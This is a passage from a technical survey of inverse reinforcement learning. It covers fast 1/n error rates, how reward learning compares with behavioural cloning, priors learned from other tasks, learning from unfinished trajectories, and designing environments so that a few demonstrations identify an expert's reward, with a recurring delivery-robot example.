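1/(1 − γ) × (ε + √(d₁/n) + √(d₂/(pn))).

Here n is the number of recorded transitions, d₁ and d₂ measure how flexible the regression and the classifier are, p is the smallest probability of any action in any state, and ε is the approximation error of the regression. The constants grow when the recordings rarely cover the actions and states that the convention relies on. When the expert is nearly perfect, p is small and the last term is large. Lowering p from 20 per cent to 1 per cent makes that term 4.5 times larger for the same n.

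The experiments compared the method with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that learns the convention's value only from steps where the expert took the reference action. With 200 trajectories in which this action was rare, the new method's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 1,000 trajectories, the errors were 0.76 and 1.48. Five times as much data therefore reduced the new method's error by only a sixth. If the error came only from sampling and shrank as n⁻¹, it would have fallen to about 0.18, so other errors probably dominated. The advantage over DeepPQR grew with the number of actions. With 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, DeepPQR's error was above 4 and the new method's was below 0.5.

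### When min-max estimation equals maximum likelihood

The bounds from 2004 and 2007 allow an error of order 1/√n after n recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for entropy-regularised experts some measures of error fall as 1/n. They study min-max estimation, which is close to Syed and Schapire's game with an added entropy bonus. For each candidate reward r, the method computes J*(r), the highest total that any policy could obtain including the bonus, and subtracts the total that the expert obtained under r in the recordings. It picks the reward with the smallest difference.

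For a single recording, this loss has a simple relation to the likelihood:

J*(r) − total recorded reward + luck = −β × Σ log π(a|s).

The luck term sums, over the trip, the V of each state the agent reached minus the V expected before the move. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state, this term is zero, so minimising the left side and maximising the likelihood give the same reward. With random dynamics, it averages to zero over infinitely many recordings, but not over a finite sample. The equivalence Sanghvi and colleagues proved for the expert's true distribution therefore doesn't always hold for a real dataset.

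Suppose the delivery floor is slippery and, in a small sample, the robot happens to slip towards the charging point unusually often. Min-max estimation compares reward totals, so it will overestimate the reward there. Maximum likelihood uses only the actions the robot chose in the squares it reached, so the slips don't inflate its estimate.

Min-max estimation has a computational advantage, however, because its loss is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The negative log-likelihood can be higher between two good solutions than at either one. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour with two reward parameters and one recorded trajectory, it is 1.29 at one setting, 1.48 at another, and 1.64 halfway between them. They leave open whether any algorithm can use the data as efficiently as possible and also run in reasonable time under random dynamics.

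### Curvature and the 1/n bound

The curvature (second derivative) of the loss measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds when the reward changes in each direction. The higher the curvature, the less a sampling error moves the minimum of the loss.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a linear reward with d features, R = θ·φ. For a single feature, the curvature is

H = (1/β) × expected sum over the trip of (feature advantage of the chosen action)².

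The feature advantage of an action is how much more of the feature the agent will collect from now on if it takes that action than it collects on average from this state. If every available action leads to the same amount of the feature, the curvature is zero and the weight has no effect on behaviour. With several features, H is a matrix equal to β times the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much information data contain about a parameter. The directions in which its curvature is zero are exactly the changes in reward that leave the expert's distribution of trips unchanged. Because H also depends on the dynamics, later methods use it to choose environments for collecting demonstrations.

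Suppose the robot on the delivery floor considers only two trips, straight to the customer or straight to the charging point, and the observer already knows the customer's reward. The curvature in r is then H = 49q(1 − q), where q is the share of trips to the charging point, and the typical error in r is about 1/√(nH).

| True r | Trips to the charging point | Curvature | Typical error in r, 100 recordings | Typical error in r, 400 recordings |
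|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 10.9 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 1.4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.045 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The last row is too optimistic. In 91 per cent of cases, a hundred recordings would contain no trip to the charging point, and the observer could then put only an upper limit on r.

The theorem measures the squared error in θ weighted by the curvature. In this example that is H × (error in r)², which is about 1/n in every row. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error is at most a constant times

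D log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²),

where B bounds the length of the vector of feature totals and λ is the smallest curvature in any direction. D is the effective dimension. It equals βd when the dynamics are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert exactly. Random dynamics add a term for luck.

The proof has four main steps:

1. The loss on the sample differs from the true loss only by θ·e, where e is the error in the expert's average feature totals.
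2. The curvature can't change abruptly. Its rate of change is at most a constant times the curvature itself, so near the best θ it stays within a factor of e ≈ 2.72.
3. The weighted error in θ is therefore at most 1.58 times the size of e, measured with the inverse of the curvature. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the feature totals as well as their range, shows that this size is of order 1/√n.
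4. The excess loss, the true loss at the estimate minus the lowest true loss in the class, is at most the error in θ times e. Both factors are of order 1/√n, so their product is of order 1/n.

The older proofs multiplied the error in the feature averages by the length of the whole weight vector. The new proof replaces that length with the error in the weights, which, unlike the length, shrinks as data accumulate.

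This argument works only when n exceeds a threshold that grows as λ shrinks. On the two-trip floor, the threshold is about 240 times higher for r = 0 than for r = 0.9. A version of the theorem without the threshold has larger constants.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved a minimax lower bound. No matter how far the observer has already narrowed the range of possible rewards, for large enough n every estimator has a weighted squared error of at least cβd/n, with probability at least one half, for some reward in that range. The proof places at least 8ᵈ candidate rewards in the range, far enough apart to count as different but so close that n recordings are rarely enough to identify the true one. With deterministic dynamics and a correct reward class, the upper and lower bounds therefore agree in their dependence on n and d, apart from logarithmic factors. Their constants differ greatly,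 since c is only about 0.00014.

If no reward in the class reproduces the expert, the estimate still approaches the best reward in the class at the same rate, but the approximation error remains. A designer or a pretrained network may supply the features, as long as there are finitely many and the reward is linear in them. More flexible reward classes have different rates.

### What 100 and 400 demonstrations buy

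The fast rate applies to squared quantities and to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution of trajectories and the learner's. This divergence is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two distributions assign to the expert's trajectories, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. The excess loss is β times the excess divergence. In large samples, with deterministic dynamics and a correct reward class, the expected divergence is about d/(2n) for d features and n recordings. With sixteen features, it falls from 0.08 after 100 recordings to 0.02 after 400. If it shrank in proportion to 1/√n instead, it would fall only to 0.04 over the same range.

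The table shows which quantities benefit. The last column gives the number of recordings that would cut the error to a tenth of its size at 100 recordings.

| Quantity | Order of the error | Error left at 400, relative to 100 | Recordings for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory divergence | 1/n | 25% | 1,000 |
| Squared parameter error | 1/n | 25% | 1,000 |
| Parameter error | 1/√n | 50% | 10,000 |
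| Performance gap, in general | 1/√n | 50% | 10,000 |

An observer who wants to know r itself therefore still needs four times as many recordings to halve the error. The main improvement over the earlier theory is a tighter bound on the excess loss and the trajectory divergence, which went from 1/√n to 1/n. The paper has no experiments, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that empirical work is needed to test how well these rates hold in practical problems.

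The performance gap in the last row is the expert's total minus the learner's under a reward that the learner doesn't know. If D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two trajectory distributions, a measure never larger than the divergence, the gap is at most of order

√(σ²D²) + BD².

Here B is the range of the total reward, and σ² sums the expected squared advantages of the expert's own actions under the unknown reward. Since D² falls as 1/n, the first term falls only as 1/√n. On the two-trip floor with r = 0.9, the estimated share of trips to the charging point is typically off by 4.7 percentage points after 100 recordings. If the unknown reward counts only the steps at the customer, this error changes the robot's total by about 0.33, compared with the expert's total of 4.68. After 400 recordings the difference is about 0.16. If the expert is very consistent, σ² is small and the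 gap can fall at close to 1/n.

If the unknown reward belongs to the class that the learner used, a more direct guarantee limits the gap to the loss caused by the entropy bonus plus twice the largest sampling error in the total of any reward in the class. The learner can remove the bonus by setting β to zero in its own calculation. The sampling term is of order 1/√n, and its size depends on how much the expert's feature totals vary between recordings. This improves on the worst-case counts from 2004 and 2007, which were the same for steady and erratic experts.

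### Copying the expert directly

The error of behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded states and actions without any reward, falls equally fast. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning by maximum likelihood achieves a squared Hellinger distance of order 1/n, provided the policy class contains the expert's policy and isn't too large. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, apart from normalisation, the rate is d/n, the same as for a linear reward with d features. The performance bound with σ² also comes from Foster and colleagues.

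Cloning is a special case of min-max estimation. Every policy π is optimal for the reward β log π, so fitting a policy from some class gives the same result as min-max estimation over the corresponding rewards, even with random dynamics and a finite sample. A reward model can therefore reduce the data needed only if the class of rewards is smaller than the policy class needed for the same task.

On the delivery floor, a reward class with one number for the customer and one for the charging point has d = 2. A table of action probabilities has four free numbers in each of sixteen squares, so d = 64. By the large-sample formula, 100 recordings give a divergence of about 0.01 with the reward model and 0.32 with the table, which needs 3,200 recordings to reach 0.01. The reward model needs fewer recordings because it uses the known dynamics to predict actions in squares that the expert rarely visited.

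The comparison reverses when the expert follows a simple rule that no reward in the class explains. For example, a robot that always turns right at a crowded square, whatever its destination, is easy to copy with one or two policy features, but rewards that depend only on the destination can't explain the turn.

A reward model can also help on long tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie that, in the worst case, common forms of cloning have errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Small deviations take the learner to states that the recordings don't cover, where it deviates further. A learner that knows the dynamics avoids this growth if the class of rewards it considers includes the unknown reward and the recordings give accurate estimates of the total for every reward in that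 class.

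## Using data from other tasks to learn a reward from a few demonstrations (2011 to 2026)

The methods described so far learn each reward from one expert's recordings, usually without any information about what similar experts want. The new owner of a delivery robot, for example, may record only two or three trips, while the manufacturer has thousands of recordings from earlier owners. Pooling all the recordings would show what the average owner wants, which may differ from what the new owner wants. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed using the large dataset to learn how rewards vary between tasks and the small one to estimate where the new task lies within that range.

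### A prior estimated from many tasks

In this model every task has its own reward, and all the rewards come from one probability distribution, the prior. The prior is itself unknown, so a further distribution, the hyperprior, describes which priors are plausible before any data arrive. One version of the calculation works as follows:

1. Draw a candidate prior from the hyperprior.
2. For each task, draw a reward from this candidate, and a temperature for the expert's softmax policy.
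3. Compute the probability that this policy takes the actions in the task's demonstration.
4. Multiply these probabilities over all tasks and use the product as the candidate's weight.

After many repetitions, the candidates that explain the whole collection well have most of the weight. The estimated reward for each task is the weighted average of the rewards drawn for it. In the main version, the rewards are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 over all states, which fixes their scale.

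Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf first tested the model on a short chain of states, with ten demonstrations split over one, two, five or ten tasks. Its advantage over a learner that copied the expert's actions grew with the number of tasks. They then generated random decision problems with a different reward for each task and one 50-step demonstration per task. The multitask model's advantage again grew as they added tasks, while a model that assumed one shared reward slowly got worse.

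### When the prior helps and when it misleads

The simplest case has one unknown number. Suppose r, the reward at the charging point, varies between owners with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that each recording gives an unbiased estimate of the owner's r, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate after n recordings is

w × (average of the n estimates) + (1 − w) × 0.5, with w = n/(n + 9).

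The 9 is the ratio of the two variances, 0.3²/0.1², so the prior counts as much as nine recordings. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the average towards the prior mean. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error for three owners.

| Recordings | Average alone | With the prior, r = 0.5 | With the prior, r = 0.6 | With the prior, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.030 | 0.095 | 0.361 |
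| 9 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.206 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.043 |

For the owner with r = 0.6, one recording with the prior is about as good as ten without it, and after 100 recordings the prior makes almost no difference. The error for the owner with r = 0.5 rises at first because the prior mean is exactly right for this owner. For the owner with r = 0.9, the prior increases the error in every row and doubles it after nine recordings.

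In general, the prior lowers an owner's expected squared error when

(r − 0.5)² < 2 × 0.1² + 0.3²/n.

With one recording, the prior helps every owner whose r is within 0.33 of the mean, and with 100 recordings that range shrinks to 0.14. A correct prior helps on average across all owners with any number of recordings, but it doesn't help the owner with r = 0.9.

The manufacturer also has to estimate the prior mean. With one recording from each of 50 owners, its estimate has a typical error of 0.045. With ten recordings from each of five owners, the error is 0.062, and even unlimited recordings of those five owners would only lower it to 0.045. Adding tasks therefore helps more in learning a prior than adding recordings of the same tasks.

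### A learned starting point and a latent task variable

If the reward is a neural network that takes images as input, it is hard to write down a sensible prior over its weights. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead learned a starting point θ for the weights. For each training task, the method takes a gradient step on a few demonstrations,

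φ = θ − α × (gradient of the loss at θ),

and measures how well the adjusted weights φ predict other demonstrations of the same task. It then changes θ to improve these predictions over all the tasks. Training across tasks in order to learn new ones quickly is known as meta-learning. Ordinary pre-training would instead look for a θ that fits all the tasks as well as possible without any adjustment.

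A starting point acts as a prior because a few gradient steps can't move the parameters far. In the one-number example, if the loss is half the squared distance from the average, each step closes a fraction α of the gap between the estimate and the average. After k steps, the average has weight w = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. If α is 0.1, one step gives it a weight of 0.1, which is right for one recording. The right weight for nine recordings, 0.5, takes six or seven steps. Xu and colleagues note that the match with a Gaussian prior is exact for losses of this kind but only a coarse approximation for deep networks. In their tests, performance kept improving up to 20 steps, even when they had trained θ to adapt in a single step.

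Their first test was a navigation game in which the agent had to reach one object, avoid two others and prefer dirt to grass. They adapted the reward in one layout and evaluated it in another with the same objects in new places. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the learned starting point did much better than training from scratch, which caught up at about 20 demonstrations. Ordinary pre-training on all the tasks did worse than training from scratch, an example of negative transfer.

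The second test used first-person views of simulated houses, with 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. In the harder tasks, the agent had to fetch an object and carry it to another place. The table gives the percentage success rates on these tasks.

| Starting point | Houses seen in training | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned for adaptation | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| Random (training from scratch) | 42.4 | 48.1 |
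| Ordinary pre-training | 37.3 | 38.3 |
| Learned for adaptation, before any adjustment | 6.0 | 4.3 |

The last row shows that the learned starting point was almost useless without the five demonstrations. On the easier tasks, which only involved reaching a place or an object, training from scratch succeeded in about 88 per cent of cases in familiar houses, and the learned starting point raised this to 91 per cent. The method needs known dynamics because it computes how often the best policy for each proposed reward visits every state.

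In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement and adjusted a latent task variable m rather than the weights. One network estimates m from a single demonstration, and another computes the reward from the state, the action and m. In a navigation problem, m might encode the position of the goal. The training demonstrations are not labeled by task.

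The reward network could learn to ignore the task variable m and produce one average reward for all tasks. To prevent this, the training objective includes the mutual information between m and the trajectories that the reward leads to, which is high when m can be worked out from the trajectory. Yu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control problems, giving it one demonstration of each new task. Its policy closed between 88 and 95 per cent of the gap between random behaviour and the expert, while a method with one reward for all tasks closed between 18 and 72 per cent. An imitation method with a similar task variable did about as well as theirs, and in these tests the inferred reward was clearly better only after the dynamics changed.

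### Learning from an unfinished trajectory

Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start learning before even one demonstration is complete. Their examples include an adviser who wants to learn a customer's investment preferences from daily trades, before a competitor does. At each time t the observer sees one more state and action, and adds the loss

γᵗ × [−log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²].

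The first term is small if the reward with parameters θ makes the observed action likely. The second penalizes differences between θ and θ̄, the prior learned from other tasks, with strength λ. To learn θ̄, Liu and Zhu fit a reward to a single trajectory from each earlier task, using the same penalty, and choose the θ̄ for which the fitted rewards best predict each task's other trajectories.

The reward starts at θ̄. After each observation, the algorithm makes one small update:

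1. Improve the policy by one step for the current reward, without solving for the best policy.
2. Simulate a trip with this policy from the expert's starting state.
3. Simulate a second trip from the expert's latest state and action, and attach it to the part already observed.
4. Raise the reward of features that are more common in the combined trip than in the simulated one, and move θ a little towards θ̄.

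Step 3 matters because an unfinished trip gives little information by itself about where the expert is going. Suppose the robot on the delivery floor has made one move to the right. Comparing only the observed squares would raise the reward of the square next to the start. If the learner's policy continues to the right from there, comparing the observed move and the continuation together also raises the reward of squares further along the corridor and of the customer's square.

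Liu and Zhu measure progress by regret, the learner's total loss over T steps minus the total for the best single θ chosen in hindsight. If the true reward and the model are both linear in the features, the expected regret is at most

D₄ + D₅(log T + 1),

where D₄ and D₅ do not depend on T. The logarithm is typical of methods whose steps shrink roughly as 1/t, as they do here, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is at most log T + 1. The penalty makes such short steps possible by giving the loss a minimum curvature in every direction.

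The guarantee is weaker for a neural-network reward because the loss can have many local minima. Over T steps, the squared gradients of the average loss so far sum to at most order √T log T. Their average therefore falls to zero as T grows, and the learner approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer reduce the loss, though a very different reward might be better.

Each state depends on the previous action, so the observations aren't independent. The proof assumes that the effect of the starting state shrinks geometrically under every policy. This limits the difference between the actual distribution of observations and the long-run distribution, where the usual analysis for independent data applies.

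The logarithmic bound is less informative than it looks, because the loss at time t has weight γᵗ. With a discount factor of 0.99, the steps after 500 carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. If the individual losses are bounded, any learner's regret therefore stays below a constant, however long the trajectory. The experiments are better evidence that the method learns quickly.

Three of them used simulated robots that had to run at a target speed, with a reward of −|speed − target| at each of 1,000 steps. The prior came from 50 tasks with targets between 0 and 3, and the ten test tasks had targets between 1.5 and 2.0. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the method came close to the expert's performance after observing about 40 per cent of the trajectory. Without the prior, it needed more than 90 per cent. A fourth experiment used real prices of 30 American stocks and simulated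 investors with different attitudes to risk. The table gives the average scores after the whole trajectory had been observed.

| Problem | Full method | No prior | Prior, but trips not completed | Prior and whole trajectory from the start | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −215 | −387 | −548 | −209 | −182 |
| Walker | −655 | −892 | −962 | −648 | −634 |
| Hopper | −477 | −670 | −691 | −456 | −422 |
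| Stock trading | 387 | 257 | 192 | 390 | 403 |

Over 1,000 steps, the HalfCheetah scores correspond to an average speed error of 0.21 for the full method, 0.39 without the prior and 0.18 for the expert. In all four problems, leaving out step 3 reduced performance more than leaving out the prior. The full method did almost as well as a version that could use the whole trajectory from the start. In the stock problem, it reached the expert's level after about 140 of 252 trading days.

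However, the choice of test tasks favoured the prior. A robot that ignored the demonstration and always ran at 1.5, the middle of the training range, would miss the test targets by only 0.25 on average, for a score of about −250. No robot can do this from a standing start, and even the expert scored −182. The investors' risk thresholds were also near the middle, between 45 and 50 in a training range of 30 to 60. The experiments therefore show how much the prior helps with a fairly typical new task, and an owner like the one with r = 0.9 would be a harder test.

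### Splitting the reward into two parts

A few demonstrations may also fail to cover the situations that a robot meets in a single task, such as a drawer in a different position. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, address this with demonstrations of other tasks and practice on the target task. Their reward for a move from state s to state s′ has two parts:

d(s, a) + λ × [p(s) − p(s′)].

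The first part, d, is a classifier that takes a demonstration and a state-action pair and estimates whether the pair is expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. It is trained on demonstrations of all the tasks. Pairs from the same task as the demonstration are positive examples, and pairs from other tasks or from the learner's own attempts are negative ones. Training on many tasks lets the classifier recognise expert behaviour in situations that the few demonstrations of the target task don't contain.

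The second part depends on p, an estimate of how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. It is zero at the expert's states, and training makes it as large as possible elsewhere without letting it fall by more than a fixed amount in one step. Training mainly uses the target demonstrations and the learner's practice, but it also uses states that the classifier confidently labels as expert.

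For a fixed p, this second part has the form of potential shaping, so its contributions largely cancel over a trip. It therefore mainly guides a learner that has strayed from the expert's route, while d contains most of the information about the goal.

Liu and Zhang tested the method on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, using 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each of the other tasks. The table shows five of the nine success rates, in per cent.

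| Task | Two-part reward | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| Block stacking | 61.6 | 25.9 |
| Opening a drawer | 94.1 | 66.4 |
| Locking a door | 57.6 | 52.0 |
| Opening a door | 97.0 | 50.2 |

The average over all nine tasks was 81.2 per cent, 24.7 points above the average of the best competitor on each task. With only five random seeds, some differences are uncertain. For locking a door, the 95 per cent interval extends almost 32 points either side of the mean. The method of Yu and colleagues averaged only 11 per cent, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the demands of training it across many tasks within a fixed budget.

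Removing the other tasks' demonstrations lowered performance in most environments to about the level of the second part alone. In block stacking, success improved when the number of other tasks rose from two to four, but not from four to eight. With 200 target demonstrations, the method no longer clearly outperformed standard methods, as the shrinkage example would suggest.

The method needs fewer demonstrations but a lot of practice in the target environment. The reward also can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch, because it changes along with the policy during training. The method is therefore more useful for performing the task than for finding out what the expert values.

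### Suboptimal recordings of the same task

Recordings of less skilled people doing the same task are another source of easily collected data. In *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues use such recordings only to choose where the learner practises. Practising from the usual starting state can require exploring an enormous number of routes. A simulator can instead start the learner partway through a recording, so it only has to learn how to continue from there. The reward is still learned from the expert's data alone, since a reward fitted to suboptimal recordings might score mistakes highly.

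For tasks of H steps, with N state-action pairs from the expert and M from the suboptimal demonstrator, they prove that the learner's total falls short of the expert's by at most

H × min{ε(1 + √(C₀/N)), Bε(1 + √(C₀/(N + M)))} + H√(C/N),

plus a term that vanishes as the number of reward updates grows. The number ε measures how far the learner's policy class falls short of the best possible improvements. B is the largest ratio, over all states, of the expert's visits to the suboptimal demonstrator's. C and C₀ grow with the logarithm of the number of rewards the method considers, and C₀ also with that of the number of policies.

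M appears only in the part of the bound about improving the policy, and that part improves only if the suboptimal demonstrator visits the expert's states often enough. The term H√(C/N), which comes from estimating the expert's behaviour, falls only with more expert data. If N equals C₀, unlimited suboptimal data improve the bound only when B is below 2. If N is a hundred times larger, B must be below 1.1, so suboptimal data are most useful when expert data are scarcest.

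The simulated robot tasks used 100 to 600 expert pairs, less than one full trajectory, and suboptimal data from an expert that took random actions 5 or 25 per cent of the time. Across five environments, including a maze with one expert trajectory, the method beat two other inverse reinforcement learning methods in four. Real novices may follow quite different routes from an expert, so their recordings could cover the expert's states less well than this data did.

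*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, considers learners that can't copy the expert, such as a robot with shorter limbs. The extra recordings should then cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. In one test, a barrier blocked the expert's route through a maze. Among the methods that practised in the environment, only the one that started from states on a feasible route learned to reach the goal. Those states came from the best feasible policy, which a learner would not normally have in advance.

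### When the new task is unlike the earlier ones

Xu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Liu and Zhu assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. They give no bound on the reward error for a task from outside that distribution. Whether more demonstrations can correct a misleading prior depends on how each method uses the prior.

In the shrinkage example, the prior's share of the estimate falls from 90 per cent after one recording to 8 per cent after 100, so even the owner with r = 0.9 eventually gets a good estimate. A Bayesian model like Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's also gets there, as long as the prior gives some probability to rewards near the true one and the demonstrations are enough to identify the true reward.

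Liu and Zhu's penalty does not fade in this way, because each observation adds to it. If the penalty gave the prior a constant weight of one quarter, the estimate for the owner with r = 0.9 would settle at 0.8, however long the observer watched. The regret bound would still hold, since the best θ in hindsight is subject to the same penalty. Reducing λ as observations accumulate would remove this error.

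When a method uses a latent task variable m, a new demonstration changes only m. If no value of m gives the new owner's reward, more demonstrations can't remove the approximation error unless the observer also retrains the reward network. Gradient steps from a learned starting point can change all the weights, so with enough demonstrations and steps they can produce rewards unlike those of the earlier tasks.

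The experiments give some evidence about moderately different tasks. Xu and colleagues found that their method still did best among those compared when it faced objects it had never seen, although the goals were of a familiar kind. Liu and Zhang drew their other tasks from a list that included closing a drawer and closing a door, and the robot then learned to open both. The robot also had demonstrations of the target tasks and practice, so its success doesn't show that the other tasks alone would have been enough.

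An observer could check whether the new owner is unusual and drop the prior if so, but this takes data too. In the shrinkage example, an estimate of r = 0.9 from a single recording is weak evidence that the owner is unusual, because about one owner in five would produce a recording at least that far from the mean. If nine recordings average 0.9, the observer has good reason to doubt the prior, because only about one owner in 200 would produce an average at least that far from the mean.

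## Choosing which demonstrations to collect (2016 to 2026)

A prior from other tasks can make up for missing demonstrations. Another option, if the observer can rearrange the expert's environment, is to make each demonstration more informative. Amin and Singh introduced this approach in 2016 and proved that a perfect expert's choices in a few well-designed environments determine the reward to any precision.

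### Variety and quantity

Suppose the delivery robot's reward is one of three possibilities. The table shows where a perfect expert drives on the open floor, and where it drives after a wall lengthens the trip to the customer from three moves to five but leaves the charging point three moves away.

| Reward at the customer | Reward at the charging point | Open floor | With the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
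| 1 | 0 | Customer | Customer |
| 1 | 0.9 | Customer | Charging point |
| 0 | 1 | Charging point | Charging point |

A robot that values the charging point at 0.9 behaves like one that doesn't value it at all when the floor is open, and like one that doesn't value the customer when the wall is up. If the robot drives to the customer on the open floor and to the charging point once the wall is up, only 0.9 fits both trips. These two trips are therefore enough to identify the value, which would remain ambiguous after a thousand trips on the open floor.

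If r, the reward at the charging point, can be any number, the trip with the wall shows whether r is above or below 0.9² = 0.81. A longer wall that adds four moves does the same for 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

Noisy experts reveal more about the reward, but demonstrations in one environment still don't determine it. Cao and colleagues count the missing information in a grid with sixteen squares and five actions, where a reward for every square and action consists of 80 numbers. The action probabilities in each square add up to 1, so even a perfectly known policy supplies only 64 independent numbers, which leaves 16 undetermined, one per square.

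Cao and colleagues proved that adding a second, sufficiently different environment can determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a test for whether two environments differ enough. For each environment, the observer stacks the matrices I − γPₐ for all actions, then places the two stacks side by side. With S states, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the combined matrix has rank 2S − 1, meaning it has 2S − 1 linearly independent columns.

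On the delivery floor, where every move succeeds and the robot can stay put, this condition holds exactly when the passages that are open on one floor and blocked on the other link all sixteen squares. That takes at least 15 of the 24 passages, but the observer can spread the changes over several floors. Blocking a single passage only reduces the free numbers from sixteen to fifteen. Two experts with the same reward but different discount factors would be enough even on the unchanged floor.

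Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. A bonus for every rainy step doesn't change any of the agent's decisions, so an observer can't infer it from behaviour.

### A choice between a known state and a gamble

Amin and Singh begin with an observer who can set all the transition probabilities and sees which action a perfect expert takes in every state. The observer first looks for the best and worst squares. To compare two squares, the observer lets the expert stay in one or move to the other. The observer can run eight comparisons at once, and each round halves the candidates, so finding the best square takes four rounds and finding the worst takes four more. Rescaling then sets their rewards to 1 and 0.

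In each of the remaining squares, the robot then has two actions. One keeps it where it is, and the other sends it permanently to the best square with probability p or to the worst with probability 1 − p. Staying earns the square's rescaled reward r at each step, and the gamble earns p per step on average, so the expert stays if r is above p and gambles if r is below p. The table shows a binary search for a reward of 0.6.

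| Choice | Chance p of the best square | Expert's action | Remaining range for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Stay | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.563 | Stay | 0.563 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.594 | Stay | 0.594 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.609 | Gamble | 0.594 to 0.609 |

After six choices, the midpoint of the range is within 0.01 of the true reward. After ten, it would be within 0.0005.

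The searches for the other fourteen squares run in parallel, so estimating the whole reward takes 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 environments. In general, the number of environments is of order log(d/ε) for d states and a largest error of ε. The search is this fast because each recording shows the expert's action in every square. If each recording shows only one choice, the same search takes 22 comparisons to find the best and worst squares and 84 gambles for the other fourteen, and the total grows in proportion to the number of states.

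The search also relies on a perfect expert, because one wrong choice sends it into the wrong half of the range. An entropy-regularised expert chooses almost at random when r and p are close, so the last steps would need many repetitions.

Few observers can send a robot to a random square. For an observer with a limited list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule, which picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of compatible rewards. This rule stays close to the best plan because an experiment never rules out more volume later than it would have earlier, a property called submodularity. If the best strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume in n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the total volume.

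They tested an approximate version on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had none. The observer placed the walls and saw the expert's full policy. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. With any single maze, the error stayed above 5.

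### Demonstrations only after mistakes

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person whose underlying preferences are the same in every task, while each task adds its own known reward. A driver, for example, always wants to be courteous to pedestrians and right now also wants to park. If the observer can set the task rewards, they can search for the underlying preferences without using gambles. In each state, the expert can stay or leave for a reference state with a reward of 0, and the observer adjusts a known bonus for staying until the expert switches. Each demonstration can cover all the states, so the number of demonstrations is of order log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states.

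Usually the observer can't choose the tasks. In that case, the learner proposes a policy for each new task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the policy's loss exceeds ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the reward at its centre. After a mistake, it does the following:

1. Compare the person's behaviour with its own. The true reward favours the person's, while the central reward favours the learner's or rates them equally.
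2. Cut the ellipsoid through its centre and discard the half that is on the wrong side.
3. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. Its volume is smaller by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))), where d is the number of unknown rewards.

The cuts never remove rewards within ε/2 of the true one in every state, so the volume can't shrink forever. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

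2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For the delivery floor with one reference square, d is 15, and with an allowed loss of 0.1 per time step the upper bound is about 2,420 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every learner makes on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, so the two bounds differ by about a factor of d. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete behaviour, the upper bound rises to order d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

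A learner can make few mistakes without estimating the reward accurately. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes, but it learns nothing more about the reward.

### Choosing the environment with the largest expected loss

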